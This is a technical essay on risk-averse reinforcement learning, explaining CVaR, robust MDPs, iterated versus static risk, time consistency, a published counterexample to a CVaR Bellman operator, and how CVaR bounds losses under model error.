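*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) repeats the error when it extends the proposition to an agent that is unsure which MDP it is in. Its first proposition also uses multipliers that depend only on the state, the action and the next state, and the proof makes the same unjustified step to arbitrary trajectory weights. The two-flip example is the special case in which the agent is sure of its MDP, so it contradicts this proposition too. The game solved later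 in the paper is sound because its adversary sees the history and the remaining budget.

A similar gap between adversaries appears in work on agents that must collect a required amount of some benefit. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) describes an agent that goes left or right with equal probability, reaches the same state either way, and then moves to X or Y. If it went left, it collects half a unit at X and nothing at Y. If it went right, it collects half a unit on the way and another half only at Y. When the adversary must fix one probability of X for both cases, the expected total is always 0.5, because any change that lowers the total in one case raises it equally in the other. If the adversary can instead see which way the agent went and set the probability of X anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 in each case, it picks 0.3 after left and 0.7 after right, and the expected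 total falls to 0.4.

### A fresh budget at every step

Memory matters here because all the steps share one budget. Much of the literature on robust MDPs avoids this by letting the adversary choose separately at each state. A set of transition models that allows this is called rectangular. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) distinguishes s-rectangular sets, where the adversary chooses separately for each state, from sa-rectangular sets, where it chooses separately for each state and action.

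An MDP from those notes illustrates the difference. One action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise, and for the other action the probabilities are swapped. The agent doesn't know $p$. If the adversary must pick one $p$ for both actions before the agent moves, the agent can choose its action by a coin toss and reach the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. An sa-rectangular adversary can use $p = 0$ for the first action and $p = 1$ for the second, so both lead to the bad state. No single $p$ permits that, so this adversary is using a model the agent knows is impossible.

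Researchers accept such distortions because rectangular problems are much easier to solve. The worst transition out of a state doesn't depend on what the adversary did elsewhere, so the agent can work backwards from the last step. Ni and Lai (2024) note in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* that for general non-rectangular sets, even finding the worst expected loss of a fixed policy is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case.

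When the adversary makes its choices separately, memory gives it no advantage. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2026), a firm allocates resources to incoming requests while an adversary picks the distribution of requests separately at each history. If the firm's policy depends only on the period and the current resources, an adversary whose choices depend only on those can do as much harm as one that remembers everything.

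Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, found the risk measure that goes with this kind of adversary. Suppose that at every state and action the adversary may multiply each transition probability by up to $1/\alpha$, regardless of what it has done before. The smallest worst-case expected loss from state $s$ onwards then satisfies

$$v(s) = \min_a \Big\{ C(s,a) + \max_{\xi} \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(s')\,v(s') \Big\},$$

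where $\xi$ lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and averages 1. By the dual representation for a single random loss, the inner maximum is the CVaR of $v(s')$. So the agent is minimising the present loss plus the CVaR of a future value which is itself defined through CVaR, and so on to the last step. This is iterated CVaR. Osogami's theorem says that the robust MDP and the MDP with iterated CVaR have the same optimal action in every state.

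Rigter and colleagues call this approach dynamic risk, as opposed to static risk, and cite Andrzej Ruszczyński's *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes* (2010) as its source. With dynamic measures like his, an optimal policy need not depend on the past, whereas the best policy for static CVaR may have to. These measures are also time consistent, which roughly means that if one prospect will look at least as risky as another tomorrow whatever happens, it looks at least as risky today. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) reviews results linking time consistency to sets of probability measures with a product property much like rectangularity.

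The price is caution that can become extreme. For the 100 fair flips at $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary may multiply by 10 at every flip and needs only a factor of 2 to make tails certain:

| Adversary | Expected tails in 100 flips |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| One budget of 10, no memory | 51.6 |
| One budget of 10, with memory (static CVaR) | 58.8 |
| Budget of 10 at every flip (iterated CVaR) | 100 |

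Iterated CVaR scores the flips as if all 100 were sure to be tails, an event with a nominal probability below $10^{-30}$. Over the whole sequence, the adversary has multiplied the probability of this event by $2^{100}$.

Part of this comes from using the same $\alpha$ in two very different roles. With $\alpha = 0.85$ at each step, the adversary can raise the probability of tails to at most 0.588, and iterated CVaR is 58.8, the same as static CVaR at 0.1. But the two match only at 100 flips. For 10,000 flips, static CVaR at 0.1 is about 5,088, or 0.509 per flip, because luck averages out and the shared budget is spread over more steps. Iterated CVaR at 0.85 stays at 0.588 per flip at any length.

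Osogami also moderates the adversary by replacing CVaR at each step with a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels. The adversary can then make the worst outcomes far more likely and still leave the better ones some probability, instead of giving them probability 0 as it does with a single small $\alpha$. This is also equivalent to a robust MDP, though the adversary still gets a new budget at each step.

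The entropic risk measure gives the same number whether it is applied step by step (iterated risk) or once to the total (static risk), a fact Osogami uses in the proof. The adversary incurs a penalty for KL divergence at each step instead of drawing on a budget, so its earlier changes don't affect its later options. With $a = 0.1$, the adversary raises the probability of tails to 0.525 on every flip, and the score for 100 flips is 51.2 under either calculation.

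When the adversary can change every step, the changes multiply, so the probability of a whole trajectory can grow by more than the limit on each step. Ni and Lai study the worst CVaR over a rectangular set in which each transition probability may grow by a factor of at most $K$. They conclude that the problem is equivalent to minimising static CVaR at level $\alpha/K$, which is right for one transition but not for many. For example, suppose a fair coin is flipped 100 times and each tails adds 1 to the loss, with $K = 1.2$ and $\alpha = 1$, so that CVaR is just the mean. The adversary can raise the probability of tails to 0.6 on every flip, for an expected loss of 60, but static CVaR at level $1/1.2$ is only about 51.5.

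### Matching the adversary to the error

A reviewer of Chow and colleagues' paper called the limit on the product of the errors unintuitive and asked whether it corresponded to anything realistic. In their reply, which NIPS published with the reviews, Chow and colleagues contrasted this limit with the usual method of estimating a confidence interval for each state separately and assuming the worst value in all of them at once. They said the usual method is often too conservative to be useful. They also conceded that they had not rigorously connected their own limit to a statistical model of how errors arise.

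*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) had already connected a different kind of budget to the probability of model errors. Its adversary may change the model's parameters at most $D$ times. If each step has a small, independent chance of error, the total number of errors is unlikely to be much above its average, and the paper gives a formula for a $D$ that the total is unlikely to exceed. For 100 steps with a 5% chance of error at each, the formula gives $D = 13$ at 99% probability, so an agent that accepts a 1% risk of more errors can plan for 13 instead of 100.

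They consider two versions of this adversary, which again differ in memory. Suppose an action leads to either of two states and only one deviation is allowed. An adaptive adversary waits to see which state the agent reaches and disrupts that one, while a non-adaptive adversary must choose the state in advance. The non-adaptive problem is NP-hard even when the uncertainty at each state is a line between two points, although it becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. The adaptive problem is easier. The agent adds the number of deviations left to the state and works backwards. At each step it compares the nominal transition with the worst deviation, which leaves one fewer deviation for later. Chow and colleagues cite this work as a sign that problems with budgets can be tractable, which is true of the adaptive version when transitions are uncertain.

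Adaptive also means that the agent notices each deviation after it happens. Mannor and colleagues give the example of planning a helicopter's route when storms may interfere, since a pilot can tell whether there has been a storm. They tested the method on a simulated shop that orders stock over 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day and 20 on an occasional rush day. When they set $D$ near the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as one computed with knowledge of the rushes. Policies that planned for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse.

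This budget resembles the one behind CVaR, except that the CVaR budget can grow as well as shrink. Taking logarithms turns Chow and colleagues' limit on a product into a limit on a sum, $\sum_t \ln \delta_t \le \ln \eta$, whose terms can be negative. In the two-flip example, heads on the first flip left the adversary with a factor of 2, more than the $4/3$ it started with. In the model of Mannor and colleagues, a deviation, once used, never comes back. This also holds in their version where a small deviation uses up only a fraction of a unit, a version suited to models that are usually slightly wrong and occasionally very wrong.

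The rectangular adversary is pessimistic, but it matches a small error that recurs at every step better than an adversary with one shared budget does. Suppose the agent believes the coin is fair, but it lands tails 60% of the time. The expected loss over 100 flips is 60, which is above the static CVaR of 58.8 at $\alpha = 0.1$. The shared budget would have to be $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million, to include this coin, although no single probability is off by more than 0.1. Iterated CVaR at $\alpha = 5/6$ allows a factor of 1.2 at each flip, which is exactly enough to include the coin, and its value is also 60.

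Another way to handle persistent errors is to include them in the nominal model. Rigter and colleagues give the agent a prior distribution over possible MDPs and have it minimise the CVaR of its total loss, which reflects both uncertainty about the MDP and randomness within it. The adversary's budget of $1/\alpha$ then limits the product of the weight on the MDP and the weights on the transitions. Suppose the agent thinks the coin lands tails either 40% or 60% of the time, with equal probability. Each flip, taken alone, still looks fair. But at $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary has a budget of 10, so it can use a factor of 2 to make the worse coin certain and still have a factor of 5 for bad luck with that coin. CVaR rises from 58.8 to about 67.

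Whether the objective should account for chance depends on how many times the agent will run its policy. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) calls the worst expected loss over a set of MDPs a natural objective when the agent will run the same policy many times in one MDP. Good and bad runs then average out, but an error in the model affects all of them.

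## Can an agent compute the policy with the lowest CVaR?

An agent that knows its MDP can compute the policy with the lowest CVaR, but only if it tracks something besides the current state, such as how much it has already lost. The standard method for solving MDPs tracks only the current state, so it fails for static CVaR. Chow and colleagues proposed a popular replacement in 2015, but it turned out in 2023 to be wrong too. An agent that has to learn from experience faces a further difficulty, because when $\alpha$ is small, most of its experience lies outside the tail.

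### A plan the agent would later abandon

The standard method, dynamic programming, starts at the last step and works backwards. In each state it finds the best action and stores the expected loss from there on, then uses the stored losses to find the best actions one step earlier. This relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the later decisions of an optimal policy must still be optimal when judged from the state in which the agent makes them. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) relates this principle to time consistency. Dynamic programming works for the mean because the expected total loss is an average of the expected losses from each possible next state, and the agent can minimise each one separately.

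*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows with a small example that CVaR breaks the principle. With probability 0.9 the agent gains 2 (a loss of −2) and the episode ends. Otherwise it reaches state B, where it can stop with a loss of 0 or take a gamble that gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1. The agent minimises the CVaR of its loss at $\alpha = 0.1$.

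| Plan for B | CVaR at the start | CVaR on arrival at B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | −0.7 | 2 |

When the agent plans from the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are those in which it reaches B. It therefore compares the options at B by their mean losses and prefers the gamble, which has a mean loss of −0.7. Once at B, the agent applies $\alpha = 0.1$ to the outcomes that remain. The worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes is the loss of 2, so the agent now prefers to stop.

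An agent that foresees this reversal has a reason to restrict its later choices. If it expects to stop at B, its CVaR at the start is 0. If something will force it to gamble there, its CVaR is −0.7. CVaR is translation invariant, so at the start the agent would accept a sure loss of up to 0.7 for a device that removes the option to stop. Once at B, it would accept a sure loss of up to 2 to switch the device off.

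The conflict arises when the agent plans again midway with the same $\alpha$ instead of carrying out the whole policy it computed at the start. Some agents replan like this at every step, including ones that use distributional reinforcement learning to learn the whole distribution of their future losses and then apply CVaR to it in each state they reach. In finance this inconsistency can cost money. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) gives a two-period example in which hedging a call option by static CVaR understates the capital the seller needs by 6%.

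Gagne and Dayan also compared three kinds of agent on a simulated grid. The agent starts at the top left. Leaving the grid on the right gains 3, leaving on the left loses 2, and falling off the bottom loses 15. Any move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often as moves to the left. At $\alpha = 0.18$, an agent committed to its original plan heads right from every square. An agent that applies the same $\alpha$ again in each square also starts towards the right, but turns back if it slips. An agent that minimises iterated CVaR heads left immediately.

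Static CVaR can make an agent more willing to take risks after bad luck. The committed agent keeps going even in the bottom row, where an agent that started there with $\alpha = 0.18$ would turn back. From the starting square, the bottom row is already part of the bad tail, so the committed agent treats risks there more like an agent minimising the mean would.

Iterated CVaR is time consistent, but it makes the agent more cautious, as in the example with 100 coin flips. In a variant of the example with state B, Gagne and Dayan add a path from B to a loss of 5. The probability of reaching this loss from the start is 1 in 10,000. At $\alpha = 0.1$, an agent using iterated CVaR scores any plan that might pass through B as a loss of 5, so it takes a certain loss of 4 instead.

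### Tracking the loss so far

Whether a problem is time consistent depends partly on what counts as the state. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) show in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* that a large class of problems becomes consistent once the state variable contains the right information. For static CVaR, the loss so far and a threshold that the agent fixes at the start are enough. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces the idea of enlarging the state back to at least a 1977 paper on expected utility. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott applied it to CVaR in *Markov decision processes with average-value-at-risk criteria* (2011).

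The method starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the lowest expected cost of holding a reserve $w$ and paying a penalty for any shortfall. Minimising over policies $\pi$ as well gives

$$\min_\pi \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_w \Big\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha} \min_\pi E\big[(Z-w)^+\big] \Big\}.$$

The agent may minimise over $w$ and $\pi$ in either order, since the result is the same. For a fixed $w$, the inner problem is to minimise an ordinary expectation, except that $(Z-w)^+$ depends on the total loss and isn't a sum of losses at each step. Chávez and Li (2026) turn it into such a sum in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*. If the agent has lost $\ell$ so far and the next step costs $c$, they count that step as

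$$(\ell + c - w)^+ - (\ell - w)^+,$$

which is the part of $c$ that the reserve does not cover. When we add these terms along a trajectory, each one cancels part of the next, and the sum is $(Z-w)^+$ minus a constant. The result is an ordinary MDP whose state is the pair $(x, \ell)$, and dynamic programming solves it. Chávez and Li prove that the best policy needs no randomness and uses nothing from the past except $\ell$.

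In the example with state B, the best reserve is $w = -2$. If the agent keeps this $w$ when it reaches B, its expected shortfall is 1.3 from gambling and 2 from stopping, so it gambles as planned. The reversal happened because the agent chose a new $w$ on arrival.

The drawback is the size of the new state space, because the running loss can take very many values or a continuum of them. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) rounds the running loss to a grid, adds a counter for the number of steps, and ends the process after a fixed number of them. The approximation can be as accurate as one likes, but an MDP with 1,000 states and 500 levels of loss has 500,000 combined states at each step. A search for the best $w$ that only goes downhill may also stop at the wrong reserve. The expression in braces is convex in $w$ for a fixed policy, but the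 lowest of several convex curves need not be convex.

### Tracking the risk level

Chow and colleagues added a different variable to the state, the current risk level $y$, which has the advantage of always lying between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy, Pflug and Pichler's decomposition theorem gives the update rule, which multiplies $y$ at each move by the adversary's weight $\xi$ on the next state. In the example, B has probability 0.1 and receives the full weight of 10, so the level rises from 0.1 to 1 at B. There the agent minimises the mean, as the original plan requires.

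To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, Chow and colleagues inserted a choice of action at each step. This gives their CVaR Bellman operator:

$$\mathbf{T}[V](x,y) = \min_a \Big\{ C(x,a) + \gamma \max_{\xi} \sum_{x'} P(x'|x,a)\,\xi(x')\,V\big(x', y\xi(x')\big) \Big\},$$

where $\xi$ lies between 0 and $1/y$ and averages 1. The value $V(x,y)$ is supposed to be the lowest CVaR at level $y$ that the agent can achieve from state $x$. Value iteration starts with any guess for $V$ and applies $\mathbf{T}$ repeatedly. Each application multiplies the greatest distance between two guesses by at most $\gamma$, so all guesses converge to the same $V$. Because $y$ is continuous, the algorithm stores values at finitely many levels and interpolates linearly between them. If $yV(x,y)$ is concave in $y$, it stays concave after each step, which keeps the maximisation over $\xi$ easy and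 the interpolation error bounded.

The paper stated that the resulting $V$ was the true optimum and that the actions attaining the minimum formed an optimal policy. If so, one run would cover every starting state and every $\alpha$. Other researchers extended the method and applied it to problems such as motion planning for automated vehicles. Gagne and Dayan used the paper's scheme with 21 risk levels to compute the committed agent's policy on their grid.

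### The counterexample

In 2023, Hau and colleagues refuted the optimality claims with an MDP that has one decision. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 it gains 10. In state 1 it can pass, which yields 0, or gamble, which loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6.

When $\alpha = 0.5$ and the agent plans to pass, the worst half of outcomes is the half that starts in state 1, and CVaR is 0. If it plans to gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of outcomes that lose 50 and another 30% that gain 10, so CVaR is $(0.2 \times 50 - 0.3 \times 10)/0.5 = 14$. The agent should therefore pass, and the true optimum is 0. The risk-level method returns a loss of −4 (a reward of 4 in the paper's terms), which no policy achieves.

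To see where the −4 comes from, let $\zeta$ be the probability that the adversary gives to state 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it can choose any value from 0 to 1, and the risk level on arrival in state 1 then equals $\zeta$. The expected losses, after the adversary has also done its worst within each state, are:

| ζ | Agent passes | Agent gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.4 | −6 | 14 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 |
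| 1 | 0 | −40 |

Under CVaR, the agent chooses a policy first. The adversary then picks the worst row for that policy, which gives 0 for passing and 14 for gambling, so the agent passes. In the Bellman operator, the agent picks its action in state 1 after the adversary has picked $\zeta$. It passes when $\zeta$ is below 0.6 and gambles when $\zeta$ is above 0.6, so the adversary can get at most −4. The method has swapped a minimum and a maximum. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because the exact equations already contain the error.

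The swap can only make the reported loss too small, so any error understates the risk. Godbout and Durand prove the same for any policy that depends on the risk level, and call the difference between the computed value and the true CVaR the evaluation gap. In this MDP, if the agent passed, the adversary could raise the loss to 0 by moving all the probability to state 1. But that would raise the risk level there to 1, at which the policy prescribes the gamble, whose mean loss is −40. So the adversary in the calculation doesn't move all of it. When the agent carries out the policy, there is no adversary. The agent arrives in state 1 with the computed risk level of 0.6, at which the method rates both actions as equally good, though their true CVaRs are 0 and 14.

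Godbout and Durand turn this into a general test. The recursion gives the true CVaR exactly when, for at least one worst-case weighting of the trajectories, we can assign a risk level to every history that meets three conditions. The levels must produce that weighting, average out correctly at each step, and lead the policy to take the actions it actually takes. A policy that depends only on the current state meets the last condition automatically, which is why the recursion evaluates it correctly.

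Several results still hold. Hau and colleagues give a new proof that the decomposition is exact for a fixed policy that ignores the hypothetical weights. The version of Proposition 1 in which the adversary has memory is unaffected, because it also concerns a fixed policy. Loss tracking is sound too, because it swaps the order of two minimisations. For VaR, a risk-level recursion finds the best policy, because the policy and the risk levels are optimised in the same direction. For EVaR, by contrast, a decomposition that Ni and Lai published in 2022 gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues' corrected version works for evaluation but not for finding the best policy.

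The refutation also applies to Rigter and colleagues' method for an agent that is unsure which MDP it is in. Their game is well defined, but the agent can react to the adversary's remaining budget, so the game's value can be lower than any CVaR the agent could achieve.

Godbout and Durand show that no algorithm can guarantee a single policy that is optimal for every $\alpha$ if the policy depends only on the state and the risk level. They use a version of the MDP with three actions in state 1. The best action is the second at $\alpha = 0.25$, the third at $\alpha = 0.5$ and the first at $\alpha = 0.75$. In all three cases the correct risk level on arrival in state 1 is 0.5, so a single policy would have to take three different actions for the same state and risk level. At $\alpha = 0.5$, value iteration picks the second action and so returns the wrong policy. They recommend training a separate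 policy for each $\alpha$ of interest.

The impossibility result does not apply to policies that track losses. The inner problem, minimising $E[(Z-w)^+]$, does not contain $\alpha$, and it depends on $w$ and $\ell$ only through the remaining reserve $w - \ell$. If the agent solves it once for a wide enough range of reserves, it can use the same solution for every $\alpha$, changing only the starting reserve.

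### Learning from the tail

These methods need the transition probabilities and a state space small enough to enumerate. Agents without those usually learn by policy gradient, which adjusts the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, after each batch of sampled trajectories. For each trajectory, the agent computes a score $s_i$, the direction in which to change the parameters to make that trajectory more likely. With $N$ trajectories, the standard estimate of the gradient of CVaR is

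$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,(Z_i - \text{VaR}_\alpha)^+.$$

The agent moves its parameters in the opposite direction, which makes trajectories with losses above VaR less likely. All other trajectories have a factor of 0, so they don't affect the update. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore puts the effective sample size at $\alpha N$. With 1,000 trajectories and $\alpha = 0.05$, about 50 affect the update.

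The gradient can also vanish. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers often overlook this because they assume continuous rewards. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the VaR of the delivery robot's fast route is 100, the loss from a fall, so no trip exceeds it and the gradient estimate is always zero. Lowering the share of falls from 2% to 1.5% would leave CVaR at 100, so the agent gains nothing from it. The gradient reappears only when falls become rarer than 1%.

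*Return Capping* (2025) keeps all the trajectories but caps returns at a threshold. In terms of losses, every loss below a cap $w$ counts as $w$. The average capped loss is then $w + E[(Z-w)^+]$, so minimising it solves the inner problem of the loss-tracking method. If $w$ is the best policy's reserve, minimising the average capped loss also minimises CVaR. For the robot, that reserve is 4, the certain loss on the slow route. The average capped loss is 6.4 on the fast route and 4 on the slow one, so the agent now has a reason to change routes even at $\alpha = 0.01$. However, it has to estimate the right cap.

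Another remedy combines an adjustable policy with one trained to minimise the mean. According to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, this works mainly when the cautious policy and the mean-minimising policy would take the same action in most states. Policy gradients of any kind also lead only to a local optimum, as Chow and colleagues pointed out.

To study how much data the problem itself requires, theorists usually let the agent query a simulator for any state and action, and count the queries needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. For static risk measures, Chávez and Li show that about $SAT^4L^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries are enough, ignoring logarithms. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the number of steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and $L$ is the steepest slope of the function applied to the total loss. $L$ is 1 for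 the mean and $1/\alpha$ for CVaR, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ this general bound is 400 times as large for CVaR as for the mean.

For iterated CVaR, *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* gives an upper bound on the number of samples needed that also grows as $1/\alpha^2$, and proves that no algorithm can improve on this dependence in general. At this rate, moving from $\alpha = 0.05$ to $\alpha = 0.01$ multiplies the data requirement by 25. The previous lower bound grew only as $1/\alpha$. The paper also identifies risk measures that no algorithm can learn to a guaranteed accuracy from any fixed number of samples. One is the pure worst case, because a terrible outcome can always be too rare to appear in the sample.

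### The worst periods in the long run

Some systems run indefinitely, and their operators care more about bad days than about the total loss. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) minimises the CVaR of the loss in a single period once the system has settled into a steady state. If each period is a day at a warehouse and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the average loss on the worst 5% of days. The measure doesn't depend on how those days are spread out, so 18 bad days in a row count the same as 18 scattered over a year. Static CVaR of the total loss can differ between these two cases.

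If the agent considers the loss in one period at a time, it doesn't need to track the running loss. For a fixed threshold $v$, it can replace each period's loss $C$ by $v + (C-v)^+/\alpha$ and minimise the long-run average with a form of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The right $v$ is the VaR of the current policy, which changes with the policy. Wang and colleagues therefore update the VaR estimate, the action values and the policy, in that order, after every period. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the VaR estimate goes up by 0.95 of a small step if the loss was above it and down by 0.05 of a step otherwise, so it settles where 5% of losses are higher. The policy moves only a little towards the actions that look best, since a sudden switch could change the distribution of losses abruptly.

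The method learns from one continuous run, without a model or repeated restarts. In simulations of machine replacement and energy storage, it came closer on average to the best CVaR than an earlier algorithm by Rojas and Lee, and it changed its preferred actions less often. Wang and colleagues prove that the first two estimates track the policy as it changes. For the policy itself, they prove only local convergence, meaning that if the policy comes close enough to a locally optimal one late enough in training, it converges to that one.

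## Which errors in the agent's model does a low CVaR protect against?

If an agent has computed the CVaR of its policy correctly, that number also limits the policy's expected loss in any world close enough to the model. Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under the policy in the nominal model, and $Q(\tau)$ its probability in the true world. Then

$$Q(\tau) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}P(\tau)\ \text{ for every } \tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E_Q[Z] \le \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z),$$

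where the CVaR on the right uses the nominal $P$. This follows from the dual representation, because the true world is then one of the reweightings open to the adversary.

The delivery robot's fast route has a CVaR of 46 at $\alpha = 0.05$. In the model, the chance of a fall is 2%, so the true expected loss is at most 46 as long as falls happen on no more than 40% of trips, which is 20 times the modelled rate. There is no such limit on the other two outcomes, because 20 times the modelled probability of each is more than 1.

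This guarantee bounds the true mean. An agent that must also keep the average over the worst outcomes low in the true world needs a smaller $\alpha$. If the true world makes no trajectory more than $K$ times as likely as the model does, then the true CVaR at level $\alpha$ is at most the nominal CVaR at level $\alpha/K$, because the factors $1/\alpha$ and $K$ multiply. For example, to limit the average of the worst 5% when true probabilities may be up to 4 times the model's, the agent has to compute CVaR at level 0.0125.

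The guarantee does not mean the chosen policy is the best one. If the robot's model is exactly right, the fast route loses 2.8 on average, and the tail-averse agent accepts a loss of 4 to avoid it.

This protection also depends on computing CVaR correctly. The risk-level method that Hau and colleagues refuted can underestimate CVaR, so the true expected loss can exceed the reported value even when the model's errors are within the budget.

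### Small errors over many steps

The factor of 20 applies to the probability of a whole trajectory, and errors at each step multiply, so small errors can exceed it. If the true probability of each of 100 transitions is 5% higher than the model's, the whole trajectory is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131, times as likely as the model implies. CVaR protects against this error only if $\alpha$ is below 0.008.

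Suppose a fault in the robot's steering persists from one step to the next with probability 0.95 in the model and 0.9975 in reality, and a fault that lasts 100 steps causes a loss of 100. The probability of this loss is 0.6% in the model and 78% in reality. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the nominal CVaR is 11.8, but the true expected loss is 77.9.

Other errors of 5% hardly matter. Suppose the wheels slip at each step with probability 0.20 in the model and 0.21 in reality. The ratio reaches 131 only if the robot slips 100 times in a row. A trajectory with 21 slips, the true average, is 1.03 times as likely as the model implies. A ratio above 20 requires at least 70 slips, and the true probability of that is below $10^{-23}$.

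Strictly, the condition fails here too, but a small correction repairs the bound. Let $\delta$ be the total probability by which trajectories exceed their caps, $\delta = \sum_\tau (Q(\tau) - P(\tau)/\alpha)^+$. We can move that excess to trajectories that still have room under their caps, which changes the expected loss by at most $\delta$ times the gap between the largest and smallest possible loss. So

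$$E_Q[Z] \le \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) + \delta\,(z_{\max} - z_{\min}).$$

For independent errors like the slips, how long the protection lasts depends mostly on the KL divergence of the truth from the model at each step, because the logarithm of a typical trajectory's ratio grows by that amount per step. The divergence for the slips is about 0.0003, so a typical trajectory takes about 9,700 steps to reach a ratio of 20. If the agent thinks a coin is fair but it lands tails 60% of the time, a typical trajectory reaches that ratio in about 150 flips.

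### Errors that no reweighting covers

If the model gives an event probability zero, no reweighting can make that probability positive, as Ganguly and Křetínský demonstrated for EVaR. A model can easily give probability zero to an event that is possible. If an agent builds its model by counting outcomes in 1,000 recorded trajectories, a disaster with a true chance of 1 in 10,000 per trajectory will be missing from the record about 90% of the time. The agent then gives the disaster probability zero, and lowering $\alpha$ does not make the agent account for it.

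A model with tails that are too thin causes nearly the same problem. Suppose the robot tips over when the wind is five standard deviations above its average. If the agent models wind speed with a normal distribution, it estimates the chance of this at about 1 in 3.5 million. If the true distribution has a heavier tail and the chance is 1 in 1,000, the model underestimates it by a factor of about 3,500, and CVaR covers the error only if $\alpha$ is below 0.0003. The agent would need to know the tail fairly well to know that it needed an $\alpha$ that small.

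The adversary also can't change the losses, so it can make a fall more likely but can't increase the resulting loss. The guarantee is easy to extend to modest errors in the losses. If every trajectory's true loss exceeds the modelled loss by at most $e$, the bound rises by at most $e$, and if the true loss is at most $c$ times the modelled loss, the bound is at most $c$ times as high. Both follow from the axioms of coherence. But if the loss function omits something altogether, such as injuries to people in the warehouse, there is no useful $e$ or $c$, and an agent that minimises CVaR will ignore those injuries as completely as one that minimises the mean.

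### The budget depends on the policy

The adversary reweights the distribution of outcomes that the model predicts for the chosen policy. If the model predicts a single outcome with certainty, the adversary has nothing to reweight, so the policy's CVaR is the same at every $\alpha$.

Suppose the robot can also go through a service tunnel. Someone has driven the tunnel 20 times, with a loss of 3 each time, and the model treats this loss as certain. The tunnel's CVaR is then 3 at every $\alpha$, so the tail-averse agent prefers it to the slow route, which has a loss of 4. If the tunnel floods on 5% of trips and the robot is then lost (a loss of 100), the tunnel's true mean loss is 7.85. The agent chose the tunnel over a route with known risks because its model left out the flooding.

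Minimising CVaR favours policies whose outcomes the model predicts with high confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Rigter describes a similar failure in agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Such an agent may fit a model to the data and then search for the best policy in that model. The policy then learns to exploit regions that the data don't cover, where the model is inaccurate. Agents that minimise the mean also have this problem, and using CVaR over chance alone does not fix it.

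### Chance within a model and doubt about the model

The tunnel's risk is missing from the agent's model because the agent lacks information about it. Rigter and colleagues use an automated taxi to distinguish this kind of uncertainty from chance. At the start of a day, the taxi's navigation system has no information about how heavy the traffic is, but it gathers this as the taxi drives. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings will delay the taxi at random however much data the system gathers. Uncertainty that more data can reduce is called epistemic, and randomness that remains in a fully known world is called aleatoric. A very slow journey often requires both, such as heavy traffic and a run of red lights.

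To include its ignorance, the agent can replace its single model with a distribution over models and update it with Bayes' rule as data come in. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that every flooding rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 20 dry trips, it puts the chance of a flood on the next trip at $1/22$, or 4.5%. It can then score the tunnel in several ways, here all with $\alpha = 0.05$:

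| Score | Tunnel |
|---|---|
| Mean loss | 7.4 |
| CVaR, over models, of each model's mean loss | 19.7 |
| CVaR of the loss, counting both kinds of uncertainty | 91.2 |
| CVaR, over models, of each model's own CVaR | 100 |

All four are worse than the slow route's 4. Under the third score, the agent would not use the tunnel until it had a record of about 1,940 dry trips.

The second score suits an agent that will use the tunnel many times. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies this score and traces it to work by Chen and colleagues on investment strategies. Rigter and colleagues minimise the third score. An agent with an ensemble of simulators can approximate it by picking a simulator at random for each run and training on the worst share of the runs. *EPOpt* (2016), an earlier method by Rajeswaran and colleagues that Foffano and colleagues cite, also trains policies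 on an ensemble of models.

The fourth score has two tail fractions, which the agent can set separately. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) argues for this separation with the example of a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the true distribution of incomes. A single CVaR at 0.05 combines differences in income with the policymaker's uncertainty about the distribution. With two tail fractions, the policymaker can average over the poorest 5% of earners and then over, say, the worst half of the distributions that seem plausible.

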